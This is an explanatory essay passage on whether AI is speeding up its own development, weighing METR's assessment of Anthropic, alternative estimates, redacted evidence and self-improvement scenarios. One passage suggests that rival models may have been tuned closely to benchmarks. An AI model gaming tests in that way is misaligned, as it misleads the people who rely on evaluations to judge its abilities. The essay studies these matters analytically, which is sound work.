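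In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He looks at the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a person would need to do it. On OpenAI's internal work, this length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on standard tests had implied.

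Present models outperform their makers on some problems, and on a much wider range of problems than Samuel's program, which only played checkers. They are still worse than their makers at other things, including research.

### How much of the research does AI lead?

Companies already use each model to help develop the next. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". Rodriguez describes leading as doing the work from start to finish with people supervising. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a systematic fault in their judgement could affect the result.

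Even a perfectly accurate index of this kind would measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people lead, or do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

There is some evidence of both. Anthropic's staff told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. One researcher said that colleagues had found very promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. This is variation and selection again, in which people still propose many of the candidates and Claude tries them out.

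OpenAI reportedly rated one of its models "High" for self-improvement in a November 2026 system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant that a model helped each researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. The next level, "Critical", covered fully automated research. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance the field, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

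### How METR measured the pace at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data for 11 weeks, from August to October. The researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

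METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR warned that the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The published part of the argument relies on an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. The research institute Epoch AI devised the original, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR plotted each Anthropic model's score against time and found that the line was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

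In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user dprkay (2026) gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period, so Anthropic gained about as much in the last year as in the two years before it. But if a point near the top of the index represents less real ability than a point near the bottom, "twice as fast" is an exaggeration.

Three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 also affect the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest of Anthropic's internal models, had put the acceleration at 1.7.

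Critics have a simpler explanation for part of the steeper line, which is that Mythos was a much larger model than its predecessors. A much larger training run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its results might come from an unusually big increase in computing power that Anthropic couldn't sustain. The philosopher Toby Ord later made the same point about METR's graph, arguing that after allowing for a jump at Mythos, the remaining progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. When dprkay drew the line with a jump, its new slope was 1.63 times the old one.

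In rough terms, if 8 of the year's 29 points came from the jump, the other 21 came from steady progress, and 21 is 1.4 times 15. Both accounts fit the past year fairly well, but without another jump in size, Anthropic would gain about 21 points next year on Ord's account and about 29 on METR's.

The estimate also falls when METR includes models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than finding something new. It also suggests that the rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would have made Anthropic's models look worse than they were.

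| How the pace is estimated | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| One line before October 2025 and one after, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| A jump at Mythos and a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| A jump at Mythos and a steeper line (Ord) | 1.4 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Full range across METR's ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |

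Every figure in the table is above 1, so Anthropic's progress has probably sped up. Whether the pace has doubled is much less certain, at least on the evidence outsiders can see.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR worked out the cause largely by elimination. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not responsible. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a steeper line only if that growth had sped up. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company whose total compute grows steadily can still put an unusually large share of it into one model.

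New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but according to Rodriguez, METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. The timing also suggested that AI was the cause, because progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

Timing alone is fairly weak evidence that AI assistance sped up progress, since progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. One good idea from human researchers can evidently speed up the whole field. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in the faster progress of late 2025.

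One tentative estimate is that AI use accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Its share of total progress is smaller. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2. AI's added help then accounts for 0.8 of the current pace of 2, or 40 per cent.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

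*Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* explains why individual and company figures can differ so much. Coding is only part of the job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Research also needs computers to run experiments, and a company doesn't get more of them when its staff work faster. If progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute, 12 times as much work on the same computers would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast.

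### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a plausible reason for secrecy, and a company that wanted to hide the speed-up would hardly have let METR announce it. But it doesn't make the hidden evidence any stronger. METR says that evidence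 made it take the doubling more seriously, but admits that much of it had several plausible interpretations, some of which its own researchers disagreed about.

Anthropic had set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that Anthropic might plausibly have passed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

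In September Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated in a November filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expected from its next models.

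The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so "not yet 2" and "about 2" are nearly the same finding. Anthropic, which has seen all the evidence, now agrees with METR about the size of the speed-up, but it also has an interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads an earlier version of the filing as making self-improving AI the core of the company's business plan, which gives Anthropic a reason to tell investors that the plan is working.

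### The laboratory as the maker

It is hard to say who or what made a model such as Mythos. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has $70.7 billion in purchases and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing. The maker also includes Anthropic's earlier models and, less directly, everyone who wrote the text they learned from.

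To outdo Anthropic, a model would have to do what the whole company does, including making a better model with the same computers. Outperforming each employee individually would not be enough. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. Anthropic is therefore still well ahead of its own models at making new ones.

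Another difficulty in dividing the credit between people and AI is that progress can depend on both. Suppose people alone make progress at a pace of 1, people with AI at a pace of 2, and AI alone makes no progress. If each gets credit for the progress that would be lost without them, AI gets 50 per cent and people get 100 per cent, which adds up to 150 per cent. The total exceeds 100 per cent because half of the progress needed both, so no calculation can divide it all into what people did and what AI did.

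It makes more sense to treat the laboratory and its current model together as the maker. Each new model then becomes part of the maker and changes what the laboratory can make next. METR's study is evidence that a laboratory with a better model makes progress faster, which is roughly what Chalmers's proportionality thesis would predict. It is not evidence about a model working alone, which is what Good had in mind.

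### Faster progress and growth that feeds itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace, progress may not go on getting faster. At 15 points a year, Anthropic needed about eight months to gain 10 points on its index. At 29 points a year, it needs about four. The next few gains of 10 points could go in several ways:

| | Months for each further gain of 10 points |
|---|---|
| AI's help grows with every gain | 2, then 1, then half a month |
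| AI's help stays the same | 4, 4, 4 |
| Improvements get harder to find faster than AI's help grows | 5, 6, 7 |

The change from eight months to four fits all three rows. Growth is self-reinforcing only in the first row, where each gain shortens the time to the next. A laboratory in the second row would keep progressing at twice its earlier speed but would not get any faster.

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) model this difference directly. According to METR, they study how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. A doubling in one year can't answer the second question because it doesn't show whether the next change will be larger or smaller.

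METR looked for shortages of computing power, data and ideas that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, and found no strong evidence of any. It said it wasn't confident, and it had changed its mind about them several times as it received more detail. Rodriguez imagines two years of progress in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. Nobody has yet observed this kind of acceleration, which is the first row of the table.

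Naam's figures give some reason to doubt that it will happen soon, since OpenAI's models improved more slowly on real work than on tests. But his argument uses little data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published figures of the same quality, so a speed-up there could be real even if he is right about OpenAI. METR's figure could instead overstate progress, because it measures tasks that are easy to mark, and research often isn't. Scores on those tasks could rise twice as fast without research ability doing the same.

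Tests can also miss progress. METR noticed that AI's mathematics scores were not rising much faster than before, even though models had begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities important for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

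Timothy B. Lee gives an example from earlier in 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, about twice as long as those the previous best model could complete. But Opus had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few left that could show the limit of its ability. The confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, which means Opus might have been no better than the previous model or about eleven times as good.
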